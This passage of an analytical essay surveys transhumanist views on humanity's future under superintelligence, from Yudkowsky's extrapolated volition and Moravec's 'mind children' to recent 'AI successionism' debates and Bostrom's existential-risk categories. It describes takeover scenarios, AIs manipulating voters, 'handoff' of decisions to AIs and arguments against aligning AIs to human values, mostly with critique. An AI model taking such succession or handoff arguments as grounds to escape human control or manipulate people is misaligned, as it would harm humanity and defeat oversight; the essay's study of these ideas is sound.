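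He then extended the idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the AI would not simply follow the majority.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to rule out a particular future than to steer humanity into one. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he thought a young AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

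Each person decides whether to upload under the 2001 Sysop plan, but under the 2004 plan, whether anyone gets that choice depends on what humanity would want on reflection. The 2004 plan's bias towards prevention helps those who would rather stay human, because enhancing everybody would be a very specific intervention and a determined minority could carry a lot of weight. But a person's own refusal is not final. If she declines because she wrongly believes that uploads are in constant pain, the AI might conclude that her volition is to accept.

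Yudkowsky recognized that it is dangerous for humans to reason this way about one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it", because people are far too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He did not think the same rule should bind a superintelligence. He considered a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway hardly better than a murderer. This argument is persuasive when the wish is deadly, but staying human is not obviously that sort of mistake, and the regret would supposedly be felt by a version of the person that has never existed.

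Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good goal for an AI was easier than designing a framework in which the goal would not automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommended the plan only to someone "extremely confident" that they could give an AI complicated goals. By then he had rejected much of his early optimism.

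### Law, trade and property

Extropians tended to distrust central control, and many preferred a form of coexistence that needed no guardian. In their view, unenhanced humans could keep their property and trade with posthumans if both lived under the same laws. Max More had argued that even a superintelligence gains from trading with others, and Robin Hanson had argued that ordinary people who owned property would prosper in an economy of uploads.

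Trade alone would not keep unenhanced humans alive. A superintelligence, like the clients of Hanson's uploaded lawyers, will not pay a human more than a machine costs for the same work, and machines may have bid up the price of the land that grows human food. Unenhanced humans also need property and someone to stop stronger beings from taking it.

In Moravec's account, shareholders would go on collecting dividends after robots had replaced every worker. For people without shares, he mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec suggested taxing the robot companies and paying the money out as pensions, while "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". The companies would need income from human customers to pay the tax, so they would compete to invent things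 people wanted. Voters would have to keep the tax moderate, because companies would leave a community that taxed them too heavily.

The companies would obey because their designers had built the law into their characters, so thoroughly that they would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". If one went wrong anyway, the others would refuse to deal with it or suppress it by force. Antitrust rules would require any company that grew too large to split up. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people drafted the laws, a task he expected to occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

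Humans could not enforce such laws themselves, so the machines would have to, and they would do so only because their designers had built them to. Moravec's legal order is therefore guardianship by many minds instead of one. Having many is safer if a single company malfunctions, since the others can restrain it, but it does not help if they all share the same defect.

It also requires that only humans vote. Moravec saw "no precedent or motivation" for giving robots the vote, and had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, since designers could make them enjoy it. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, rejected the view that moral status depends on species, and held that posthuman persons could have at least as much moral status as humans do now. If so, it is hard to justify denying them a vote. But posthumans who can copy themselves would soon outnumber everyone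 else, and could then vote to end the pensions.

Copying also threatens property. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the solar system were divided again each time somebody created a new person, humanity might clone itself into poverty within three subjective seconds. He proposed dividing it once, among the people alive at the singularity, and requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person enough to live on. A Sysop could easily enforce this rule, but without one, the owners of Earth would have to rely on the honesty of neighbours who could take the planet from them.

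### What the unenhanced were promised

Transhumanists knew that many people would not want to join them. Bostrom wrote that they sought a world in which people "may choose to remain unenhanced or choose to be enhanced" and others would respect either choice. He said that people are not disposable, and that it would be wrong to let existing humans die to replace them with better ones. He also suggested that the ideal society might allow people to form independent, secluded communities where they could follow traditional ways of life.

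Bostrom attached conditions to this, because outsiders would have legitimate worries about security and vulnerable people inside a community might need protection from it. A secluded village would therefore probably be under some supervision, much as Yudkowsky's Old Earth would. He also admitted that nobody yet knew what kind of society posthumans would live in, and that beings with such different abilities would find it a challenge to live together happily.

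In his *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley told frightened readers that if the singularity went safely, they could "continue to live Singularity free much as you do today", though he thought the chance of it going wrong was then high. He also called the singularity the time when things change in a way that makes everything different. Both statements can be true, just as an Amish farmer can live much as his great-grandfather did in a country full of computers. But the farmer relies on that country's army and courts, and people on Old Earth would similarly depend entirely on superintelligences for their safety, even if their daily lives were free of the singularity.

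Bostrom and Worley could say what transhumanists intended, but posthumans would have to keep these promises, and even a sincere transhumanist who became posthuman might no longer feel bound by them. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with "the soul that it was originally". If such a mind might feel little for its former self, the unenhanced humans it once lived among can hardly expect it to feel more for them.

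### Annas and the fear of a first strike

The health lawyer George Annas thought ordinary people and posthumans would not live together peacefully. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) quotes his remarks at the World Conference against Racism in 2001. Given human history, he considered it extremely unlikely that the two groups would regard each other as equals. Ordinary people might see posthumans as a threat and "imprison or simply kill them before they kill us". Or posthumans might come to see ordinary people as an inferior subspecies and enslave or slaughter them pre-emptively. He called the result "genetic genocide".

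Annas emphasised contempt, but fear alone could have the same effect. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each side, striking first leaves a side with 60, and being struck first leaves it with nothing. A side that waits does better on average only if the chance of being attacked is below 40%. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, so a rumour could raise both sides' estimates above 40% and lead them to strike, even though both would have preferred peace.

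Bostrom answered this kind of worry without naming Annas. He wrote that there has always been a risk of one group enslaving or killing another. Societies created laws and institutions to guard against this, he argued, and these work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who had none, rather than a division into two species. Like Hanson, he pointed out that tall people do not band together to kill short people, or short people to kill tall ones.

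This reply is good as long as enhancements are modest, because people who differ only by degrees have no obvious dividing line along which to form an alliance. But it does not cover a superintelligence, which differs far more from everyone else.

Fear is also less likely to start a war if ordinary people could barely hurt a superintelligence. It would have little to gain by striking first, and so would humans if their attack was sure to fail. The danger of a pre-emptive war is greatest while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, as they would be when de Garis's Cosmists first left Earth. Once the superintelligence is much stronger, humans have more to fear if it wants their land or doesn't consider them at all.

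Bostrom trusted institutions to handle ordinary enhancement, but he treated a being that could take over the planet as a separate problem and did not rely on the law to restrain it. For superintelligence, he wanted something close to Yudkowsky's guardian. He wrote that its creators would be obliged to make sure it was humane, and that its top goal should be friendliness to humans. Before running it, they should have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternatives. Not all transhumanists shared his optimism, since fewer than half of those who answered a 2007 survey believed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society.

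### Safe, comfortable and without a say

Moravec came close to predicting that humans would survive in good health and great comfort but have no influence over what happens next. His retired humans would still have the vote, but the companies that served them would develop ever more accurate models of human psychology to sell them things. The superintelligences would then manipulate people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters might still choose their own tax rates without really governing. Vinge imagined something similar even among his best hopes, when he suggested giving those who remained unaltered "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

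It seems better to count this as coexistence than as replacement, while admitting that coexistence can be a bad arrangement for humans. The people concerned are still alive and may be enjoying themselves, which makes a large difference to them. There is still a case for calling it replacement, because machines would have taken over everything humanity used to do, and a historian looking back might say that the machines had succeeded humans and kept some of them.

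How poor such a life would be depends partly on what "no say" means. Most people today have a good deal of control over their own lives and almost none over the future of the world, and few feel deprived. But once greater minds were in charge, no group of humans, however large or determined, could change course if things started to go wrong. Even someone who cared only about comfort would have reason to mind, because the comfort would last only as long as those minds kept providing it.

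It also matters whether people can leave. A pedestrian on Yudkowsky's Old Earth has turned down an offer to become something greater, but if the offer stays open, she can still accept it and gain a share in deciding the future. Moravec's humans can also leave, but they must give up their home and their vote. The hardest case is the children of those who stay. Yudkowsky described an offer to everyone alive at the time of the singularity, which leaves out anyone born on Old Earth afterwards. Bostrom wanted future generations to have the option too, which would require somebody to go into the secluded communities and tell the children what their parents had refused.

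## Replacement: machines as humanity's accepted successors

Replacement differs from coexistence in that no biological humans remain. Its supporters accept or even welcome this because they believe something better will carry on. It need not be violent. People might live in comfort and have fewer children in each generation, while machines took over whatever they had been doing.

Moravec made the best-known case for replacement in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). His paper "The Age of Robots" is in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, so extropians had direct access to his argument. Max More edited the proceedings but did not share Moravec's willingness to let machines replace humans.

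### The argument from descent

*All quotes from Hans Moravec's* Mind Children includes his prediction of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". He denied that this would be oblivion, basing his view on a theory about what humans pass on.

Moravec wrote that human DNA holds about a billion bits of information, which evolution accumulated by trial and error over some three billion years. Learning is faster than evolution because an animal can acquire a new behaviour without growing a new body. Language and then machinery made the accumulation faster still, and a growing share of what people inherit now lies outside their genes, in libraries and computers. Moravec argued that this culture still needs humans to maintain it, but that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human DNA will be "out of a job" because culture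 will no longer need humans.

His case for accepting this has four steps:

1. Machines will do everything humans do, and do it better, so they will displace humans.
2. The machines will inherit human culture, including its goals and values.
3. Descent by culture makes someone our descendant as much as descent by genes does.
4. The machines are therefore our children, and their succession continues humanity.

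Hans Moravec called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*. He concluded that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

### Whether machines will displace humans

Moravec based his timing on an estimate of the brain's computing power. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying roughly ten results a second, and the vision programs of the 1980s needed at least 100 instructions to compute each result. So the retina's work is equivalent to a billion instructions a second, about the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer at the time. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, a compromise between these two ratios, and got ten trillion instructions a second for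 the whole brain.

The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer would in forty. Even if the compromise figure for the brain's computing power were ten times too low, these dates would be less than seven years later. A bigger problem is that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right program. Moravec expected robotics to produce this program by retracing the evolution of animal minds.

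He thought competition would keep people building better robots, "barring cataclysms", because every improvement would make somebody richer or more powerful. In a 1995 statement preserved by Elon University, he said that reversing the evolution of technology would be worse, because "most of us would starve". The risk of starvation is a good reason to keep existing farm machinery, but it does not rule out stopping short of a robot that can replace its makers, since nobody yet depends on one for food.

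Moravec wrote that robots would displace humans from essential roles and then, "rather quickly", could displace them from existence. The second displacement may be likely, but it doesn't follow from the first. Horses lost nearly all their work to engines, and they still exist because people like them. For humans to be displaced from existence, the machines' goals would have to involve taking the resources humans use and not include keeping humans. If this is inevitable, that is a reason to prepare for it rather than to welcome it.

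### What the machines would inherit

The publisher's synopsis of *Robot*, as listed by the bookseller Blackwell's, quotes Moravec saying that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". In his design for how this might happen, a robot has a simulator that can model other people's states of mind and a conditioning system that discourages whatever leads to trouble. Moravec reasoned that if a programmer makes the robot register trouble whenever the simulator detects distress, the robot will learn to act kindly.

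Kindness therefore has to be built into the machines, and somebody could leave it out. A contributor to an online discussion, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, argued that mind children would not think or feel like humans, if only because they would face different survival problems. Machines that destroyed humanity but kept its culture would have inherited that culture in one sense, but humans would hardly have called them heirs.

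Moravec's own forecast gives further reason to doubt that humanity's successors would share its values. He wrote that the future belongs to the "wild" machines beyond human control and not to the "tame" ones, which are the most likely to share those values. The Futurist (1999) quotes his prediction that the diversity of the post-biological world will be "astronomically greater" than that of life on Earth. A world with that range of minds will contain many with almost nothing in common with humans.

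### Culture against genes

The most attractive part of Moravec's argument is the claim that culture counts as much as genes. Genes usually survive a person's death, reshuffled in relatives, while most of what the person learned is lost. Moravec thought this was the wrong way round for anyone who identifies with their mind. He called people "human chauvinists" if they would prefer a genetically engineered superhuman to a better robot merely because the superhuman kept more of the original human limitations. Adoption also supports his view, since hardly anyone thinks an adopted daughter is less of a daughter.

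But an adopted daughter is already someone who can be happy or miserable, and her parents value her for that as well as for what they teach her. Descent of either kind may matter less than Moravec supposed. It would be little comfort that cruel machines were ours, and wise and happy visitors from another star would have much the same claim to the future as equally wise and happy machines, although the visitors had inherited nothing from us. Most people would probably still feel that they had lost something to the visitors that they had not lost to the machines, so descent seems to count for something, but it doesn't settle whether a successor is acceptable.

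### Whether the successors would be conscious

If the machines feel nothing, they will inherit human culture without experiencing it, but Moravec believed they would feel. He saw "the beginnings of awareness" in robots' models of the world, and expected this to develop into consciousness comparable with a human's. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, a reply to Searle, he defended the idea that meaning can exist in patterns. The same kind of pattern in a computer's memory can represent a number, a sound, or, in a robot, a belief or a feeling. Biologists were finding that brains also encode feelings as distributed patterns of activity.

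In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert objects to inferring consciousness from human-like behaviour. He imagines "sensory mimics", people who receive only symbolic information through certain senses. A visual mimic might get the message that a tomato is red and talk about it convincingly without seeing any colour. If this is possible for one sense, a machine might conceivably lack experience in all of them. A civilisation of such machines could then fill the galaxy, debate philosophy and write elegies for humanity without being conscious.

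Moravec's deeper answer almost removes the question. *Existence as Ascription* holds that "an interpretation" connects a mind's inner experience to the machinery running it. In a July 1999 message, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, Moravec explained that the last chapter of *Robot* starts from the view that robots can be conscious and concludes that all universes are equally real. This conclusion doesn't help his case for succession. If it is true, there are real universes in which humans flourish forever and others in which machines do, whatever anyone builds here, so it is hard to say what a successor would add.

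### Whether the people replaced agreed

The comparison with children would be incomplete even if the machines were conscious and had admirable values. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and their children don't displace them before then. Most people also have some part in the next generation, whereas a few laboratories would build the machines. Everyone else would be a parent of the machines only in the sense of belonging to the same species as the engineers.

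Moravec's advice to bow out when we can no longer contribute is harsher than it sounds. Human parents do not lose their right to live when they stop being useful. Moravec did want humanity to have a comfortable retirement, but only "before we fade away". His idea of a contribution may also have been narrow. He told Platt that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", which is true, but most people don't judge their lives by how much science they produce.

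How humanity ends matters a good deal. If everybody now alive lived out a full life, and people freely chose to build robots instead of having babies, no one would have been killed or coerced, and the only remaining question would be whether the robots were worth having. Moravec's word "usurped" suggests something less voluntary, as does his expectation that wild machines would eventually return to take the Earth. Bostrom rejected that kind of succession, writing that it would be wrong to let existing people die in order to replace them with better ones.

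### The Shiva-Singularity

Yudkowsky also came to a kind of acceptance, though not on the grounds that machines would be humanity's descendants. He set out his reasons under Solidarity, one of his descriptive principles, which a singularitarian could reject. He argued that humanity cannot go on forever with minds of the present kind. If it survives another thousand years, someone will create a superintelligence whatever the safeguards, and in a few hundred billion years the universe will become unliveable anyway. People can only affect whether a superweapon or a superintelligence comes first, and a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. He added that delay would condemn people already alive to die of old age, and he wanted to keep his four grandparents, who were all still living.

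He then considered the worst case, in which people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including every singularitarian. He thought everyone might still be able to share the goal of this "Shiva-Singularity", presumably named after the Hindu god of destruction. Dying while creating something better seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

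This was a thought experiment, not a plan. He hoped for Apotheosis, his name for endless growth for every human being, and called the Shiva-Singularity significantly less attractive. He described it partly because he thought a possibility frightens people less once they have faced it openly.

Still, the comparison with old age is misleading. When a woman dies of old age, her children, her neighbours and the things she cared about outlast her, but a Shiva-Singularity would destroy them too. A war that kills everyone is a fairer comparison, but it depends on that war being unavoidable. If humanity could otherwise last another thousand years, choosing extermination now would give up about forty generations of people. Even if everyone could share the goal, it doesn't follow that everyone does. Yudkowsky required his singularitarians to accept their own deaths, but not to ask whether other people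 accepted theirs.

### Whether a greater intelligence would know better

Calling the exterminator "something better" assumes that a superintelligence's aims would be worth more than the lives it ended. Yudkowsky gave his reason for thinking so in his principle of Intelligence, where he wrote that "intelligence is the essence of morality". His argument seems to be that deciding what to do requires thought, and better thought finds better arguments. People in the past got moral questions wrong because nobody had yet invented the arguments that would have corrected them. Yudkowsky believed that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as much remained to discover. On this view, a far greater mind would discover it, so if that mind disagreed with humans about what matters, the humans would probably be wrong.

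He considered the possibility that superintelligences would find no meaning in human life and break people up "into spare atoms". He wrote that they might be right, in which case humans enhanced enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide.

The historical part of the argument is reasonable, but all its examples are human. People who changed their minds about slavery already had sympathy, and arguments led them to extend it to those they had left out. A mind that started without sympathy might never develop it, however well it reasoned. A skilled fraudster may understand his victim's interests better than the victim does without caring about them. Bostrom had made a similar point in 1998, when he doubted that intelligence alone would lead a machine to exchange its goals for worthier ones.

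If humans cannot judge a superintelligence's ethics, they also have no way to notice a mistake, because they could not tell a wise superintelligence that ended humanity for a good reason from a defective one that did it for no reason.

By the April 2001 revision, Yudkowsky was less confident. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He now marked this as only "probably true", and whether such ethics would resemble kindness and love as "unknown". He wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". There is little need to design an AI to be benevolent if intelligence guarantees benevolence. He would still not hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good, but he allowed that there might be no ultimate good, in which case he would choose Apotheosis as the meaning. His acceptance of extermination therefore now depended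 on an objective morality that required it. He kept part of the older view in wanting a Friendly AI to equal or exceed humans at moral philosophy instead of following one fixed brand of altruism.

### Telling replacement from extinction

Replacement and extinction can describe the same events. The only difference is whether the person describing them thinks the successor has enough value to make the end of humanity acceptable. Suppose two people both expect machines to take over all work, the last human to die peacefully in 2150, and the machines to go on to settle the galaxy. One thinks the machines will have rich and happy lives, so this person is content and describes the outcome as replacement. The other thinks the machines will have no inner life, so this person describes it as extinction and considers it the worst thing that could happen.

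These two disagree about whether the machines have experiences, which is a question of fact. A third person might accept that the machines are conscious and happy but still believe that their happiness cannot make up for losing humanity, and no discovery about the machines would settle that disagreement.

People disagreed about whether it would matter if the machines all broke down a year after the last human died. Someone who saw the machines as only clockwork would think very little more had been lost, while Moravec would have considered it a second catastrophe, and perhaps a greater one. But a person could care about the breakdown without advocating replacement. The contributor who doubted that mind children would feel like humans thought it would be "particularly worrisome" if humanity were exterminated and the machines then quickly went extinct. That implies that the machines' survival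 is worth something, yet the same writer wanted people to consider devoting "every waking hour" to preventing such machines.

Other cases depend on how humanity ends. Someone may admire the machines that succeed humanity but condemn the killing that made room for them. She does not accept the succession, so by the definition used here she is describing an extinction rather than a replacement.

Before applying the test to uploads, one has to decide whether an uploaded person has survived. The publisher's synopsis of *Robot* also promises that many people will upload themselves, and that "we will become our children and live forever". If an upload is the same person, those people have not been replaced, even if no biological humans are left. But if an upload is only a copy, as Filiss argued, the same future is a replacement at best.

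### Worthy successors in 2025 and 2026

The position has new advocates, and companies are now trying to build the machines they argue about. Daniel Faggella hosts an interview series about the "worthy successor". The page for one episode, *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, describes the series as exploring posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The episode's guest was Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

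The word "worthy" adds a condition that Moravec's argument lacked, since a mind child is a descendant however it turns out. When Robert Wright interviewed Faggella for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), they discussed whether it matters if the AI is sentient, the traits of a worthy successor, and which kinds of succession to avoid. The condition is an improvement, but it leaves open who decides that a machine is worthy. They would have to decide before the machine took over, when they had the least evidence of how it would use its power.

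Some who accept the phrase do not want a machine to inherit everything. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Faggella interviewed Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI and philosophy. Going by the title, the successor is a whole civilisation, which might still include humans.

David Shapiro once believed in replacement but no longer does. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he reports that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro also draws on Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's scheme, genes dictate what trees and insects do, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign their bodies as well as their minds. Shapiro finds it unassailable that no law of nature keeps humans superior. That may be so, but it shows only that better machines are possible, and a duty to step aside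 needs a separate argument, as it did in Moravec's case.

A modern essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, also relies on a premise similar to Yudkowsky's old one. It argues for a "handoff" of decisions to AIs because AIs will make much better decisions than humans. It favours AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy, and argues that a world that locks in values close to present human ones probably misses "almost all possible value". The essay considers the objections that a handoff would disenfranchise people and that the moral truth might be alien to them. Humans could live on after a handoff, so it is not the same as replacement. But anyone who trusts the AIs' judgement that far would have little ground to object if the AIs judged that humans should no longer exist.

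Several recent statements that people have read as calls for replacement are less definite. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines" (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). Musk's sentence treats the spread of superintelligence as a success for humanity, but it leaves open whether any humans would still be alive.

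Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in 2017 to describe the alternative to merging with machines, but he preferred merging. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

The press has sometimes blurred the difference between hoping for humanity's end and accepting it. The writer David A. Price called the people in AI who are at ease with that end "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's summary of his essay is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but it describes some of these people only as "pretty okay with" it. Others are merely resigned to AI taking control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently,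 which he called "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that this leaves little room for human self-determination. Because humans survive in this scenario, it is a bleak form of coexistence rather than replacement.

### What the critics now dispute

Journalists have started to call the belief in worthy machine heirs "AI successionism". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argues that the term is dangerous because it is too narrow. According to Torres, a much larger movement, which Torres calls TESCREAL, also wants posthumans to take over from the biological species, but wants them to be "extensions of us", for example uploads. The first three letters of the acronym stand for transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism.

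The objection has some force, because someone who refuses to upload gains nothing from knowing that the beings who displaced them used to be human. But for those who do upload, it matters greatly whether they survive or something else does, and using a single label for both outcomes obscures this difference. Torres also attributes the wish to usurp biological humanity to most of the movement, which does not fit Bostrom's stated position in 2003 that people should be free to remain unenhanced.

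Some successionists have moved far from Moravec. According to a definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel, which Torres quotes, they believe that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it is therefore wrong even to align them with human values. Moravec saw machines as our children because they would share our goals. Someone who objects to giving them those goals has to rely on the machines finding better ones themselves, as Yudkowsky did before he began to qualify the idea.

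Other critics ask why anyone finds the view appealing. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace its structure to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In *Robot*, a period of ease on Earth gives way to a "Mind Fire" of pure thought that burns across the universe. Geraci and Robinson compare the belief in such a paradise, followed by the overthrow of biological life, to the thousand-year reign of Christ before the New Jerusalem. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people find it painful to watch AI progress while believing that it may end in disaster, and that an ideology that makes the disaster desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain.

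Both explanations are plausible, and Yudkowsky's remark about "scare power" fits the second quite well. Neither shows that the belief is false, since people can take comfort in something true. But both are reasons to check the argument more carefully where it is most consoling, such as Moravec's assurance that the machines will share our values.

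## Extinction: superintelligence as a disaster to be prevented

Extinction here means the loss of humanity with nothing of comparable value in its place. Someone who fears it may expect the same events as Moravec and disagree with him only in thinking that the machines would not make up for that loss. Between 1993 and 2002, several of the people who worked out how a superintelligence might kill everyone also hoped to see one. They agreed far more about the danger than about what to do.

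### How the argument took shape

The argument has four premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and sooner or later somebody will.
2. Its goals need not include keeping humans alive.
3. It would have the power to pursue those goals whatever humans did.
4. If its goals were wrong, nobody would get a second try.

Building one may therefore end humanity, even if nobody involved wants that.

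Vinge supplied the first and third premises in 1993. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He argued that nobody could prevent or confine a superintelligence, and he suspected that its arrival would surprise even its makers. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In that case there might be no near misses to learn from. But he wrote little about what goals the machine would have. He named physical extinction as one possibility, cited Drexler's remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens, and then discussed fates he thought might be scarier.

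In his *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley ranked the possible disasters by how much computation would survive them. The worst was the end of all computation in the universe, which he thought very unlikely. Next came the end of all intelligent computation, after which intelligence might at least emerge again. "Grey goo", nanotechnological machines that consume everything to copy themselves, could cause this. So could a "dumb" AI with very good hardware that was told to love its creator and responded by turning the universe into copies of him. Worley considered these minor concerns because he thought any serious project would easily avoid them. He worried more about an "evil AI" that took all matter for its own use, including the matter in other intelligent beings.

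In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined programmers mistakenly turning one of a machine's subgoals into its highest goal. When someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine is neither evil nor dumb, since it can rebuild the solar system. It is also harder to guard against than Worley's dumb AI. A request need not be unusually foolish to be dangerous, because more computing power helps with almost any difficult problem.

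The second premise is only that a superintelligence might have fatal goals, so it is easy to accept. To conclude that a superintelligence probably would have them, one has to show that most of the goals people are likely to give it would be fatal. Bostrom didn't claim this in 2002, and wrote only that "we might make a mistake". He also presented the third premise as an assumption, and More's doubts about how quickly a superintelligence could gain control of the economy count against that premise.

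The fourth premise is Bostrom's main addition. People learned to live with fires, epidemics and car crashes because each disaster left survivors who changed their habits. He argued that learning from failure this way is futile when one failure would be the last. How much this matters for AI depends on how suddenly it improves. If machines become more capable over decades, people may be able to learn from the failures of weaker ones first, but a jump like the one Vinge described would leave no time for that.

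Moravec's version of the argument requires no programming mistake. Joy (2000) quotes it from *Robot* in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Ten million years ago, North and South America were separated by a sunken isthmus of Panama. After it rose, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec reasoned that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to humans by competing for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxes could delay this, perhaps for a long time. In this version, the second premise is true of the market as a whole, even if a fairly harmless machine runs each company.

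### Bangs, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four categories. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but can never become posthuman. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

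AI and uploads appear in three of the four categories, and a successful ban on them could belong in the other:

| Outcome | Category | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with mistaken goals annihilates humanity | Bang | No |
| A superintelligence with mistaken goals takes over, and a poor posthuman world results | Shriek | Possibly |
| One upload improves itself far beyond everyone else and stops others from following | Shriek | Possibly |
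| A small group picks the first superintelligence's goals and imposes its own values | Shriek | Possibly |
| Competition among uploads and machines eliminates whatever is not productive | Whimper | Possibly not |
| A stable world government stops technological progress for good | Crunch | Yes |

Bostrom's upload scenario resembles the one den Otter had feared in 1999. If uploading comes before human-level AI, one upload might suddenly make itself superhuman while everyone else is still roughly human. The future would then reflect "one particular egoistical upload's preferences". Bostrom called this a shriek rather than a bang because a posthuman mind survives. He added that such a world might even be worse than worthless.

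The whimper is a slower version of Moravec's market. Uploads and machines can copy themselves almost instantly, so those that spend nothing on unproductive "hobbies" will outcompete those that do. The survivors might not be conscious. Bostrom thought the only protection might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. It could favour the hobbyists, for example by taxing the others.

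The giant calculator does not fit Bostrom's definitions well. A bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to die out, but the calculator is intelligent and comes from Earth. Presumably he thought that a mind which only calculates preserves nothing of value. If so, whether an outcome counts as a bang depends on whether the successor preserves anything of value, the same judgement that separates extinction from replacement.

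The crunch is more controversial. If humanity lived contentedly for another million years with the technology of 2002, Bostrom would have to call this an existential disaster, though many people would call it a success. He assumes in his definition that humanity's potential lies in becoming posthuman, so a permanent ban on superintelligence counts as a failure even if it saves everyone's life. He also considered whether a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it must, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left this question open, and Yudkowsky and More later disagreed about it.

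Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster, from all causes, below 25%. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30% for human extinction, and Kurzweil's belief that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". These were personal judgements that nobody had the data to settle. Bostrom suspected that people underrate dull disasters because their ideas about the future come from films. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out with no warning and no successor, while plenty have heroes defeating robots.

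### Build AI first and ban nothing

Yudkowsky still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology when he wrote the *Singularitarian Principles*, because he expected nanotechnology to cause "a planetwide and very short war". One might expect him to have favoured delaying nanotechnology as well. His principle of Nonsuppression opposed this, for four reasons:

- Some people thought nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI would exterminate humanity, while others thought the reverse. If each side sabotaged the other, less far-sighted organisations would end up in charge of both technologies.
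- A ban in the Western democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists. Yudkowsky compared it to refusing to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War, which might have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin.
- Fear of technology spreads. A law on nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws on AI and brain enhancement.
- Nobody understands the situation well enough to choose. Nanotechnology research might even turn out to be necessary for AI hardware.

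He supported efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, and opposed only attempts to stop their development. He also considered a project "fair game" if it deliberately moved against someone else's.

The truce in the first reason makes sense only if it is safe to be wrong. If people who fear AI and people who fear nanotechnology agree not to obstruct each other, both technologies go ahead. If either fear is justified, everyone dies unless the first technology to arrive can neutralise the other. Yudkowsky was counting on AI to do that, but den Otter had pointed out that an AI could arrive in time to prevent a war and still kill everyone itself.

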